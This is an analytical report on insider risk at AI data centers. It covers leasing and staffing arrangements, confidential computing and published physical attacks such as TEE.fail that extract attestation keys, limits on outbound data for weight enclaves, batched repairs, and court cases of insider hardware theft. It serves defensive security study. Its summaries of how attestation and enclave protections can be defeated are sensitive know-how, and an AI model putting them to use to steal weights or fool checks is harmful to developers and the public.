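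Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. The ratio means little, because the first figure covers six months of spending and the second is a multi-year commitment, but the company clearly gets its buildings mainly by leasing them.

Lease arrangements vary, even with the same landlord. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) profiles TeraWulf's campus at a former coal plant in New York, where AI XPV Platform owns the chips, Fluidstack leases the buildings, and the user is "Anthropic (likely)". Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) adds that Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's rent. In Kentucky, Anthropic leases directly from TeraWulf, and Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield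 AI Strategy to the Test* notes that renewals could extend that lease to 30 years. Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic* reports that TeraWulf now prefers projects where it is both owner and operator, so its own staff or contractors probably run the Kentucky buildings.

In August, Anthropic announced another set of dedicated sites with Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that will develop, operate and lease them. Funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie and the Singaporean investor GIC will own Theseus (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). The announcement named no locations, so there is no public information about who will staff the sites.

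| Site | Building | Chips | Who runs the site | Developer using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, with outside firms for building services | SpaceXAI and Anthropic |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe and its investors | Oracle | Crusoe and Oracle | OpenAI |
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf, leased to Fluidstack | AI XPV Platform | Fluidstack, probably with TeraWulf's building engineers | Probably Anthropic |
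| TeraWulf campus, Kentucky | TeraWulf | Not established | Probably TeraWulf | Anthropic |
| Hut 8 campus, Louisiana | Hut 8, leased to Fluidstack | Not established | Fluidstack manages the clusters | Anthropic |
| Monarch, West Virginia | Nscale | Nscale | Nscale | Anthropic, from late 2027 |
| Theseus sites | Theseus | Not announced | Theseus | Anthropic |

The Louisiana row comes from ICT Business' *Anthropic Signs New US Data Center Power Deal*, and the West Virginia row comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The table covers only some of the large sites and overrepresents Anthropic, because Anthropic had to disclose more than its competitors for its listing.

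### Sites that change hands

Memphis also shows that an owner's staffing choices may do little to help the developer whose model ends up on the machines. xAI built Colossus 1 for Grok before xAI became part of SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centers and rented it out. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, a French article on SpaceX's prospectus, puts the rented capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and 2. SpaceX also planned to train its next Grok model at Colossus 2.

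For Anthropic, the technicians that xAI recruited as its own staff are therefore a competitor's employees. The prospectus leaves Anthropic the owner of its models and data, but this doesn't keep a SpaceXAI technician out of the server. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but from early 2027 either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. A tenant that might leave that soon has little reason to pay to vet the landlord's staff again, and the landlord has little reason to redesign its procedures for that tenant.

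Other sites have changed developers before opening. Nscale planned its West Virginia campus around Microsoft, which withdrew, and Anthropic took its place. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* records that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. In July 2026 SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reported talks that could make Meta a landlord to another competitor. In such cases the incoming developer tends to inherit the building's existing workforce. A developer gets the full benefit of choosing the staff only if it builds for itself and stays there.

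### Warranties and leased chips

A company that owns its data center may still need outside engineers to repair the servers. A server maker can make its warranty conditional on repairs by its own engineers or by people it has certified, as Lenovo does for accelerator replacements. An owner that lets an uncertified employee do the work risks paying for the next failure itself. When a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, most owners would rather let in an approved engineer.

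Owners have some ways around this. They can get their own technicians certified, keep spare servers and ship the broken ones out, or buy enough machines to negotiate the right to do their own repairs. Google and Amazon design many of their own chips and servers, so they depend less on an outside manufacturer for those machines. A recently founded developer buying the newest NVIDIA systems is in the worst position, because in the first months the manufacturer may be the only company that knows how to fix them.

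Leasing the chips adds another party, the chips' owner, which has an interest in certified servicing and may want the equipment back in working order. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and facility contracts run for 20. On those terms, the halls will need refitting several times within one building contract. Each refit brings back the cabling and installation crews, who are among the hardest workers to replace with permanent employees because nobody needs them between refits.

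### What the cloud operators say they do

The large cloud operators would add that ownership by the developer is unnecessary, because they have organized the work so that contractors pose less of a risk. In their published security descriptions, they generally claim that people who can enter the hall can't log in to customers' systems, that technicians don't know which customer is using a given machine, and that drives that held customer data don't leave the site intact.

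The first claim depends on how repairs work. A technician receives a repair order with a rack position and a part number, but has no account on the machine. The engineers with accounts work remotely and normally have no badge for the hall. To read a customer's data, someone in one group would need a partner in the other or a way to physically defeat the machine's protections. The separation is probably weakest when a manufacturer's engineer runs diagnostics on a faulty server, since that person can physically reach the open machine and has some access to its software.

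The same system also hides the customer. The cloud's scheduling software assigns work to whichever machines are free, and rack labels are internal numbers. Operators erase or physically destroy failed drives before releasing them, giving up the manufacturer's credit for a returned part if necessary. Failed accelerators are too valuable to shred, so they still leave the site.

Outsiders have checked these claims unevenly. A SOC 2 audit can cover records of destroyed media and whether a technician's account has privileges it shouldn't have, and customers can usually read the results under a confidentiality agreement. The audit confirms the separation on paper for the accounts sampled, but measuring how many technicians could find out which customer a rack serves would take an experiment. NCC Group's favorable review of Amazon's Nitro servers, which came up in the argument over Anthropic's policy,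 examined the system's design and did not test the staff of any building.

In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American compliance systems in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strictest of their models for AI would include in-person inspections, government penetration tests and protection for whistleblowers. They rated self-regulation, which is close to the present arrangement, low on both security and likelihood of compliance.

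This weakness also applies to owners, perhaps more strongly. A cloud company has customers who ask for an audit report, but a developer that uses its own building for its own models has no such customers, so no outsider asks for one unless a regulator, an insurer or an investor takes an interest. If the developer employs poorly vetted cleaners, outsiders may never find out.

### Experience against control

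A mature operator has an insider program that a new owner can't buy with the building. The program has investigators, a way for workers to report a colleague, and rules about when a manager may look at someone's badge history. It also has years of records showing what ordinary work looks like, including how often technicians visit racks. Without those records, an alarm for unusual visits isn't useful.

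Learning to supervise contractors is especially hard at a new site, where hardware fails more often in the first months, the technicians don't know each other, and contractors are still finishing the next hall. Anthropic (2025) announced that its first $50 billion of sites with Fluidstack would be custom-built facilities in Texas and New York, and Fluidstack (2025) expected them to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 in construction. Fluidstack has to recruit for these sites while it is still building the company. SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026) reports that it raised its Series A, normally a startup's first large round of investment, only in July 2026. It had rented out computing power for years, but not on campuses of this size.

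SpaceX is growing even faster. It reported 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September 2026, and Elon Musk said he would be surprised if it had less than 13 by the end of 2027. Even half of that would almost quadruple its capacity in 15 months, and many of the people responsible for noticing a suspicious colleague would then be new themselves.

The established operators' experience is imperfect evidence of better security. They developed their programs to protect thousands of customers from ordinary theft and misuse, and nothing public shows that these programs would catch a technician recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Developers can also hire experienced people. xAI wanted at least five years of experience managing vendors for its facilities post, and a company with SpaceX's money can recruit security managers from Amazon or Google, though this would weaken the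 programs they leave.

During a site's first years, an established program probably protects against a lone technician better than a new one the developer designs itself. This changes if the operator itself is the threat or refuses to adopt protections the developer wants. A developer that rents a dedicated site from a young operator could end up with neither an established program nor the freedom to design its own, unless it uses its position as the only customer to write strict staffing terms into the lease. Anthropic may have done so at its Direct sites, but those terms aren't public.

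### Anonymity when one developer fills the campus

Keeping technicians from knowing which customer uses a machine works best in an ordinary cloud region. A technician who wants a particular company's data there has to find it among thousands of servers that look alike, and the scheduler may move the work to another machine the next day. This gives some protection to a copy of a finished model running among other customers' workloads, at least against someone without access to the scheduling system.

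A dedicated campus loses most of that protection because its customer is usually publicly known. Epoch's ranking lists Amazon's Indiana site as "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle". Anthropic announced that it was taking all of Colossus 1. In November 2026, Better Data Center Project's study *How AI is powered* included a map of Anthropic's computing commitments. Investors and local governments also want to know who will pay the rent, and developers have reasons to advertise their capacity.

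Leaving a customer unnamed doesn't hide its identity for long. SpaceX's third-quarter filing called its largest disclosed customer only "Customer B", and Bloomberg, citing a source, soon identified it as Anthropic. At Lake Mariner, Epoch AI used satellite images, company statements and a drone video of working cooling units to estimate when the first building began operating. Its *Methodology* says that images may not show clearly who owns the chips or who uses them, which is why Epoch puts "likely" beside Anthropic's name. But a technician who works inside every day, talks to colleagues and sees which company's staff visit can probably settle the question within a week.

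The technician may still not know what a given rack is doing. Some racks on a campus train new models, others run finished ones, and the rest may be idle or under test. A large model is also usually spread over several accelerators, so one device may hold only part of it. This makes a theft harder to plan, but less so on a campus where many racks run copies of the same model, because a thief who can't choose the rack has a fair chance of being sent to a useful one. A saboteur doesn't need to choose a rack if every machine belongs to the developer he wants to harm.

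## The case for limiting what anyone at the rack can take

Neither an owner nor a landlord can be sure that everyone with a badge is trustworthy, so some security engineers would rather design the hall to limit the harm anyone inside could do. They can build machines that reveal nothing useful when opened, and arrange the work so that people open them less often. Both approaches work the same way whoever owns the building, and a developer can estimate the cost of each.

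### Hiding the weights from the person at the machine

Operators can encrypt weights on drives and on the network, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model, which leaves them readable in its memory. Confidential computing closes part of this gap. The processor sets aside a protected region, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the rest of the machine, including the cloud company's own operating system, can't read.

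A developer also needs proof, called attestation, that a distant machine has this protection switched on. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. When the machine starts, the chip measures the software it loads and signs a report of the result with a key derived from that secret. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If both checks pass, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

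*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends confidential computing to accelerators. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the machine encrypts traffic between the processor and GPU and between GPUs. The GPU also produces an attestation report, and it releases its session keys only after the whole chain of reports passes verification.

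With confidential computing, a cabling worker who tapped a link between two accelerators would record only encrypted traffic. If a technician altered the server's software, the measurement would no longer match and the developer would not send the weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on weights, notes that the report strongly recommends confidential computing, when available, for SL4 and SL5.

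The protection is weaker inside the accelerator. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory even in confidential mode. Access rules keep other software out, but someone who could physically probe the memory could read the weights. The paper argues that encrypting this memory too would slow every calculation prohibitively. The memory shares a package with the processor, so it should be much harder to reach than the memory modules on a server's main board.

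*CloakLM* is a program that scatters the weights around the GPU's memory, so that they are hard to reassemble from a stolen copy. It runs at close to normal speed. Jain and colleagues claim only to make theft harder, and an attacker who controls the server's operating system can defeat the scattering.

Confidential computing also adds delays, which Jain and colleagues put at about 10 to 20%, and they say that most models in service run without it. Every machine that handles the weights has to use it, since one unprotected server would expose them. This is harder for a developer that rents from several clouds, with different chips in each, than for one with a single uniform fleet.

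### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

The companies that sell this hardware don't claim that it will withstand a person with tools. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial threat models, which define the attackers a product is meant to stop, exclude physical attacks. They therefore don't cover a technician with an open server, who is the main concern here. The document is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the AI labs.

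The draft also finds that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the protected virtual machine on the main processor fully controls the GPU's setup, so anyone who compromises it also undermines the GPU's protection. A weakness in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose a model running on an NVIDIA chip.

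Researchers have found several such weaknesses. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists BadRAM among the papers at a leading security conference in 2025, and Battering RAM and TEE.fail among those in 2026. BadRAM required about $10 of equipment and brief access to a server's memory, and AMD responded with a firmware update. Battering RAM required placing a device that cost about $50 inside the server. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM and a similar attack called WireTap worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the type in current servers.

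In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their attack setup for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. It gave them the keys that an Intel machine uses to prove it is genuine, while Intel's checks still rated the machine as fully trusted. They could then pass NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without any protection.

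Intel and AMD both consider such attacks out of scope. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that the new work doesn't change the company's earlier position. SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix, and Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it can't update the memory encryption in existing processors. An earlier consumer version of Intel's technology resisted this kind of attack but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up that resistance to protect up to a terabyte.

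TEE.fail requires both physical access and system accounts. If a cloud operator really does give these to different people, a lone contract technician has only one of them. A manufacturer's engineer running diagnostics comes closer to having both, and a host company acting on its executives' orders, as in Habryka's scenario about Anthropic, already has both. Confidential computing in its present form therefore probably stops cleaners and cabling workers and makes theft harder for ordinary technicians, but it can't be relied on against the host company.

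An attacker outside the data center could also buy a server, extract its attestation keys at leisure, and use them to persuade a developer that the machine sits in a reputable data center. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organization running a data center sign a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it owns. The developer would check that certificate along with the ordinary attestation, and the organization could cancel it for any machine it sells or suspects. In a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

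The scheme's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines. Sakurai makes the organization responsible for its physical security and, as of 2026, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Chuang and colleagues observe that users are turning to services that confirm a machine's location, and advise them to make sure they trust their cloud. With either remedy, a developer knows which company has custody of the machine but still has to find out who that company allows to reach it.

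US government guidance has a similar gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the standards agency NIST, names contractors among the insiders who could steal or sabotage models and recommends confidential computing to keep data from the data center's operators. It leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, and the personnel to a separate effort.

### Tamper protection and a limit on what can leave

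Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to close these gaps themselves. Each accelerator would control its own memory and prove its identity directly to other accelerators, without relying on the server around it. Tamper protection would cover every place where data exists unencrypted, including the compute cores, and could erase the data if someone opened the package. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, already removes the need for users to trust the main processor. Commercial chips will take longer because such features take years to develop. The draft therefore urges developers to press chip makers now if they want SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

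A limit on outbound data could arrive sooner, and it doesn't depend on catching anyone. In the draft's design, weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that run only approved software, and hardware caps how much data can leave each enclave per second. Even if a thief took over every machine in an enclave, the cap would still limit how fast they could copy the weights out.

If the weights take up two terabytes and outbound data is capped at 100 kilobytes a second, sending them out would take about 231 days of continuous transfer. The same cap would allow roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes per token (a token is a short piece of a word), which is plenty for a company's own researchers.

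Limiting outgoing data is harder when a campus serves the public. If each of the example campus's 100,000 accelerators produced 100 tokens a second, an illustrative rate, the campus would send out about 40 megabytes a second, and a thief with use of all that bandwidth could take the weights in 14 hours. Dividing the campus into 100 enclaves with separate caps would stretch this to about 58 days for a thief who controlled only one. The thief would also have to use the enclave's whole allowance, so its customers would stop getting answers and someone would presumably investigate. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send. They suggest saving bandwidth by, for example, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

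A cap on outgoing data works only if it covers every route out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from a research institute interested in verifying international AI agreements, makes a similar point about network taps, which have to intercept all or nearly all communication to be effective. People in the hall could add a route, for instance with a small wireless device or an extra cable, or carry data out themselves. The draft standard requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above the limit, so someone has to take a drive out of the building from time to time, and would have to do so regularly if one model were trained across several sites.

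The draft's rules on staff suggest that its technical controls can't make the person at the rack harmless, since the rules would otherwise be an unnecessary expense. Even with those controls, the draft lets only people with the highest level of vetting move about unescorted in the areas that hold protected systems, and it requires two of them at a time.

### RAND's secure inference data center

Most of these measures try to secure a general-purpose data center. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead describes one built only to run finished models for users without letting the weights out. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified, to check the rules the parts use to communicate.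 The design leaves out every nonessential feature to keep those proofs manageable.

RAND aims for SL5 and says that such a facility could be built today with proven technology, whereas its 2024 report considered SL5 out of reach. The two are compatible because the new design gives up much of what makes an ordinary data center useful, with little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the performance of a working site is still unknown.

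Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices in their March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They began with the losses that an AI data center must avoid, then removed every process step and feature they could do without. Their design tolerates delays and interruptions, has no networking, restricts what may physically enter, and keeps very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside."

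A developer that sells a chatbot or a coding assistant can't accept most of these limits, because its customers expect the service to be available all day and to improve every few months. It could more easily use such a site for a small number of its most dangerous models. The design doesn't cover training. Machines at a site with minimal staff will also still break at the usual rate, which encryption doesn't change.

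### Repairs in batches

The simplest way to keep technicians out of a hall is to leave broken machines where they are, which engineers call fail-in-place. Software moves the work to other machines, and a crew repairs the broken ones in a batch months later, or not at all. AI operators already have half of what they need for this. Guo and Tomlinson recommend software that keeps running through hardware failures, for example by recomputing only the part of a training step that a failed machine lost.

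The main drawback of infrequent repairs is idle capacity. If 10% of accelerators fail each year at a steady rate and nobody repairs anything for six months, about 5% will be broken when the crew arrives. But if one failure takes a whole eight-accelerator server out of use, about 33% of servers will be idle by then. Each server can expect 0.4 failures in six months, so its chance of having none is e^-0.4, or 67%. The average idle share over the six months is about 18%, because every server works at the start.

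The 10% is an assumption. If every failure needs a person and failures are spread evenly over the servers, operators' published failure rates give the following results.

| Failure rate | Failures per server in six months | Servers idle after six months | Average idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 10% of accelerators a year | 0.40 | 33% | 18% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, hardware interruptions only | 0.33 | 28% | 15% |
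| IBM, in *ReviveMoE*, 2 to 5% a month, if of servers | 0.12 to 0.30 | 11 to 26% | 6 to 14% |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, 0.1% a day, if of servers | 0.18 | 17% | 9% |
| The same cluster at its first rate of 2% a day | 3.65 | 97% | 73% |
| Ten to twenty repairs a day on the example campus | 0.15 to 0.29 | 14 to 25% | 7 to 13% |

At the measured failure rates, a settled fleet would lose between a tenth and a quarter of its servers in six months. The table's two simplifications probably make this estimate too high. Resets clear some faults, and failures tend to recur in the same bad machines, so they disable fewer separate servers than the formula predicts. However, the fifth row shows that a new cluster can fail so often that sealing it in its first months, when contractors are most numerous, would be unworkable.

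The assumed rate leaves an average of about 2,200 of the campus's 12,500 servers idle. At an assumed $300,000 a server, that is about $660 million of equipment. At the estimated ten to twenty repairs a day, it would be between $260 million and $500 million. A company might accept that much idle equipment for the hall that holds its best model, but not for all its computing power when accelerators are scarce.

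More frequent repairs leave far fewer servers idle. With monthly repairs at the assumed rate, about 6% of servers are idle by the end of the month and 3% on average. Losses also fall if each failure disables less hardware. If a server could keep running with seven working accelerators, the loss after six months would be close to the original 5%. Recent NVIDIA systems instead join 72 accelerators in one rack. At the assumed rate, about 97% of such racks would have at least one dead accelerator after six months, so operators would have to run nearly all of them with dead accelerators.

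Batching barely reduces the amount of repair work. After six months, about 4,100 servers would be idle, and at an hour each, 25 technicians working eight-hour days would need about three weeks to repair them. Few operators would keep 25 extra people on the payroll for two such campaigns a year, so they would probably bring in contractors, as they do for refits. A monthly batch of about 800 servers would take the same crew four days, which a permanent team could fit around other duties.

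Servicing machines in batches lets the operator empty the hall first. Before the crew enters, the operator can move the models to another hall, erase the drives and cut the power, which clears the accelerators' memory. The crew then works on machines that hold no weights. This is hard for a single server in the middle of a live hall, where the neighboring racks keep running. Emptying a hall requires a spare one to take over the work, and so more idle machines, but it protects the weights without any assumptions about what a technician could do to a running chip.

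### Sealed halls and robots

Microsoft took the idea furthest in 2018, when it lowered a sealed steel container of servers, filled with dry nitrogen, to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for about two years without maintenance. The company later said six of the 855 underwater servers had failed, compared with eight of 135 in a group on land. Its engineers suspected that much of the difference came from the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people bumping into components. Microsoft has since said it is not building undersea data centers.

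The counts are small, but they suggest that keeping people out may prevent some failures, which would make the estimates above too pessimistic for a sealed hall. The trial is a poor guide to accelerators in other respects. Even the group on land lost only about 6% of its servers in two years, while published rates for AI clusters imply losing 10% or more in six months. AI servers have more parts and run hotter, and a hall of them needs liquid cooling, which can leak. Microsoft could also afford to write off a container of ordinary servers.

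Robots could make repairs without people entering the data hall. Naver, the South Korean internet company, opened a data center in Sejong in 2023 where one kind of robot stores and retrieves servers in the warehouse and another carries them to the server rooms. Alibaba has described a robot that replaces failed hard drives, and several companies sell robotic patch panels that move fiber connections by remote command. Other operators use walking or wheeled robots for inspection rounds. Most of these machines carry equipment, inspect it, or handle one type of part.

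Replacing an accelerator is much harder. Lenovo's procedure takes two people and a lifting device, and any of the server's many other parts could be the one at fault. Manufacturers would probably have to redesign their servers so that a robot could grip the parts before it could do most of the work. A robot that could only push parts back into place would still be useful, because that is often all a repair needs. In a sealed hall, it would leave the crew far fewer machines to repair when they finally went in.

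Robots need servicing, and for a specialized machine the maker's own engineer will often do it. A robot on wheels can drive out to a workshop away from the servers, so the engineer never has to go near them. But the engineer does have to enter the server room to service a robot fixed to the racks, such as a robotic patch panel, or one that breaks down in an aisle.

The engineer's access to the robot's software may matter more than the visits. A robot that can open any server in the hall, at any hour, has better physical access than most technicians. Whoever can send it commands, perhaps through the maker's remote support connection, also has that access, and could use it in every building where the maker has customers. The robot does keep a complete record of its movements, and it can't be bribed or blackmailed, although the people who update it can. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI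 agents as insiders, and a maintenance robot seems to fit that category at least as well.

### Damage and theft that encryption doesn't stop

Encryption doesn't stop an engineer from cutting the power or cooling. A sealed hall may be worse off after such an attack, since nobody is inside to notice a leak early and a small permanent staff can't repair a lot of damage quickly.

Recovery could be slow for any site. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report warning that waits for Chinese-made generators, transformers and other parts could grow longer if China wanted to keep a sabotaged American data center offline. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drone strikes on March 1 damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, interrupting power and setting off fire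 suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. An insider with access to the electrical rooms or the sprinklers could cause some of the same harm more cheaply.

A technician could also sabotage a machine less visibly. Attestation shows that a machine started with the right software, but not that its chips calculate correctly, so it would miss a part damaged on purpose. Guo and Tomlinson note that even factory tests miss many defective chips. They also warn that malicious firmware, the low-level software built into components, can survive a reinstalled operating system or a replaced disk. Attestation should catch altered firmware if it measures that firmware, which is easier to arrange for the main processor than for every network card and storage controller in a server.

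Hardware theft also remains a risk. An accelerator whose memory is erased when it loses power is worth as much to a reseller as any other, and fail-in-place may make it easier to steal. Thousands of dead servers would sit in the racks for months, already reported as offline, and many would still contain seven working accelerators. A missing card might go unnoticed until the next repair crew opened the server, and the crew would then have to work out which previous visitor took it. Unique chip identifiers could help trace the card, but only if its next owner connects it to a service that checks them.

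## What recorded cases show about insiders with physical access

No technician appears to have stood trial for stealing a model from a GPU hall, so evidence about how such insiders behave has to come from similar jobs, such as guarding a Bitcoin data center or collecting old computers for destruction. The sources for the cases below are court papers, statements by prosecutors, police or the companies involved, and news reports based on them.

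This leaves out the most famous story of the kind. Journalists have reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence helped carry sabotage code into Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, in the 2000s. The story may well be true, but the reports rely on unnamed intelligence sources and disagree about who the engineer was. A 2019 account described an Iranian, and a 2024 account named a Dutchman.

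### A guard at an Icelandic data center

In December 2017 and January 2018, a gang broke into four Icelandic data centers that housed Bitcoin-mining machines and tried twice to break into a fifth. Modern Consensus' *New documents shine a light on Iceland's 'Bit Bitcoin Heist'*, which draws on the charge sheet and court papers, mentions an insider only in the last burglary. At a site in Borgarnes, the gang unplugged 28 machines in about five minutes without an insider. An alarm drove the thieves off at the fifth site.

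The last burglary was at a data center of the hosting company Advania. The thieves wore a style of guard uniform that the security company had retired in 2014, and they switched off the alarm with a code unchanged since that year. They seemed to know where the cameras were, and police later found a hand-drawn plan of the server room in the ringleader's jeans. The guard on duty that night had been in phone contact with the ringleader.

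Crowdfund Insider's *Six Alleged Bitcoin Mining Equipment Thieves Convicted in Iceland* cites local reporting that this burglary yielded 225 of the about 350 machines the gang stole. The one theft with an insider therefore produced nearly two-thirds of the haul. The court sentenced the guard, Ivar Gylfason, who denied taking part, to 15 months in prison and the ringleader to four and a half years. Neither account establishes who employed Gylfason or what he expected to gain.

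The old code was at least as serious a failure as the guard. Anyone who had worked there since 2014 could have known it, and the operator could have changed it without vetting anybody.

Police traced the gang through a witness who had noticed a white van near the first site, then through car rental records, road cameras and phones. They never recovered the machines. Forensic Focus' *Digital Evidence Confirms Players In Major Bitcoin Heist*, a case study promoting the phone-forensics company Cellebrite, says the data center owners were reluctant to publicize the break-ins for fear of upsetting foreign investors. It says the investigation began because the owner in Borgarnes went to the police.

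### Devices that somebody had paid to destroy

Nikhil Parekh worked from 2019 to 2023 as a driver for an IT asset disposition (ITAD) company, which destroys old computers and phones for customers including US federal agencies. *ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices* (Staub, 2025) identifies the company as Wisetek. In February 2025 Parekh pleaded guilty to conspiring to sell stolen goods. Between July 2022 and August 2023, he and a fellow driver took devices they were supposed to destroy and sold them to second-hand electronics shops, while Wisetek's customers still received certificates of destruction.

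The *Government's Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, shows which safeguards failed. Drivers scanned devices into Wisetek's tracking system at pickup, but the thieves took some after the scan. Wisetek frequently sent Parekh and his accomplice out together, so the colleague who might have reported him was sharing the money. Shredding at the customer's own site didn't prevent theft either. In March 2023 the pair spent two days on such a job at an agency's warehouse in Maryland and took custody of more than 400 laptops, 1,300 smartphones and 70 servers. Some of that agency's devices later turned up in a shop.

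The owner of the shop in Haymarket, Virginia, bought the devices even though he noticed government asset stickers on them. At least one device was still connected to government cloud software. Agents found 258 devices at the shop two weeks after the delivery. The owner had paid a first installment of $1,000, of which Parekh passed on $300. Parekh estimated that only 10 to 15% of the devices were "clean," meaning unused or nearly so.

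Investigators seized more than 500 devices from various shops, but Parekh had trouble remembering how many thousands of devices he had taken. A judge sentenced him to a year's probation and about $10,000 in fines and restitution (Staub, 2025, *Former Wisetek driver sentenced for ITAD theft*).

Kyle Marks, a consultant whom Staub interviewed, advises customers to compare their list of devices shipped with the disposal firm's list of devices received. This would reveal the theft of a device before the scan. It would have missed most of what Parekh describes, because both lists would have matched. A developer sending out failed drives would do better to erase them first or have its own employee watch each one go into the shredder, both of which it can do in a rented building.

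The same prosecutors have handled similar thefts by a contractor and a direct employee. *Former Department of Justice Contractor Sentenced to Prison* (2026) reports that Javan King stole more than 4,800 government phones while working for the department. He was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and ordered to repay about $1.3 million. *Former DC Government Employee Pleads Guilty to Theft and Trafficking* describes the information technology manager of a city health agency, who stole government laptops and sold many of them. He was probably one of the people responsible for keeping track of the agency's laptops.

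### Dummy servers for the inspectors

Companies that worry about missing hardware usually count it. A criminal case involving the server maker Super Micro suggests how people who understand these inventory checks might get around them.

In March 2026, the Department of Justice announced an indictment against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of these servers were sent on to China in violation of US export controls. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

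Super Micro's compliance team wanted to confirm that the buyer still had the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants therefore placed thousands of non-working replicas at storage sites, including a warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a US Department of Commerce inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker putting labels and serial number stickers on the replicas beforehand.

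The defendants may contest these charges, and the announcement doesn't establish whether either set of inspectors believed what they saw. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says the alleged conduct broke its policies and circumvented its controls (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, a contractor. If the allegations are true, two senior employees and a contractor worked together against the company's auditors to make sales.

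Reading serial numbers off boxes checks little beyond the labels. Attestation is a better test in a working hall because an empty case can't pass it. It doesn't work on machines that are switched off, such as the broken servers in a fail-in-place hall, so an auditor would have to open a sample of those and look for the accelerators.

Checking the buyer may work better than checking the goods. Within two weeks, prosecutors brought another smuggling case involving servers with NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA told CRN, in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it. This is the company's own account, but it describes a control applied before the hardware left.

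### Staff whom outsiders recruited

The thieves in Iceland and Washington wanted equipment to sell or use themselves. A foreign intelligence service would more likely want someone who can give it access, and it has time to find that person.

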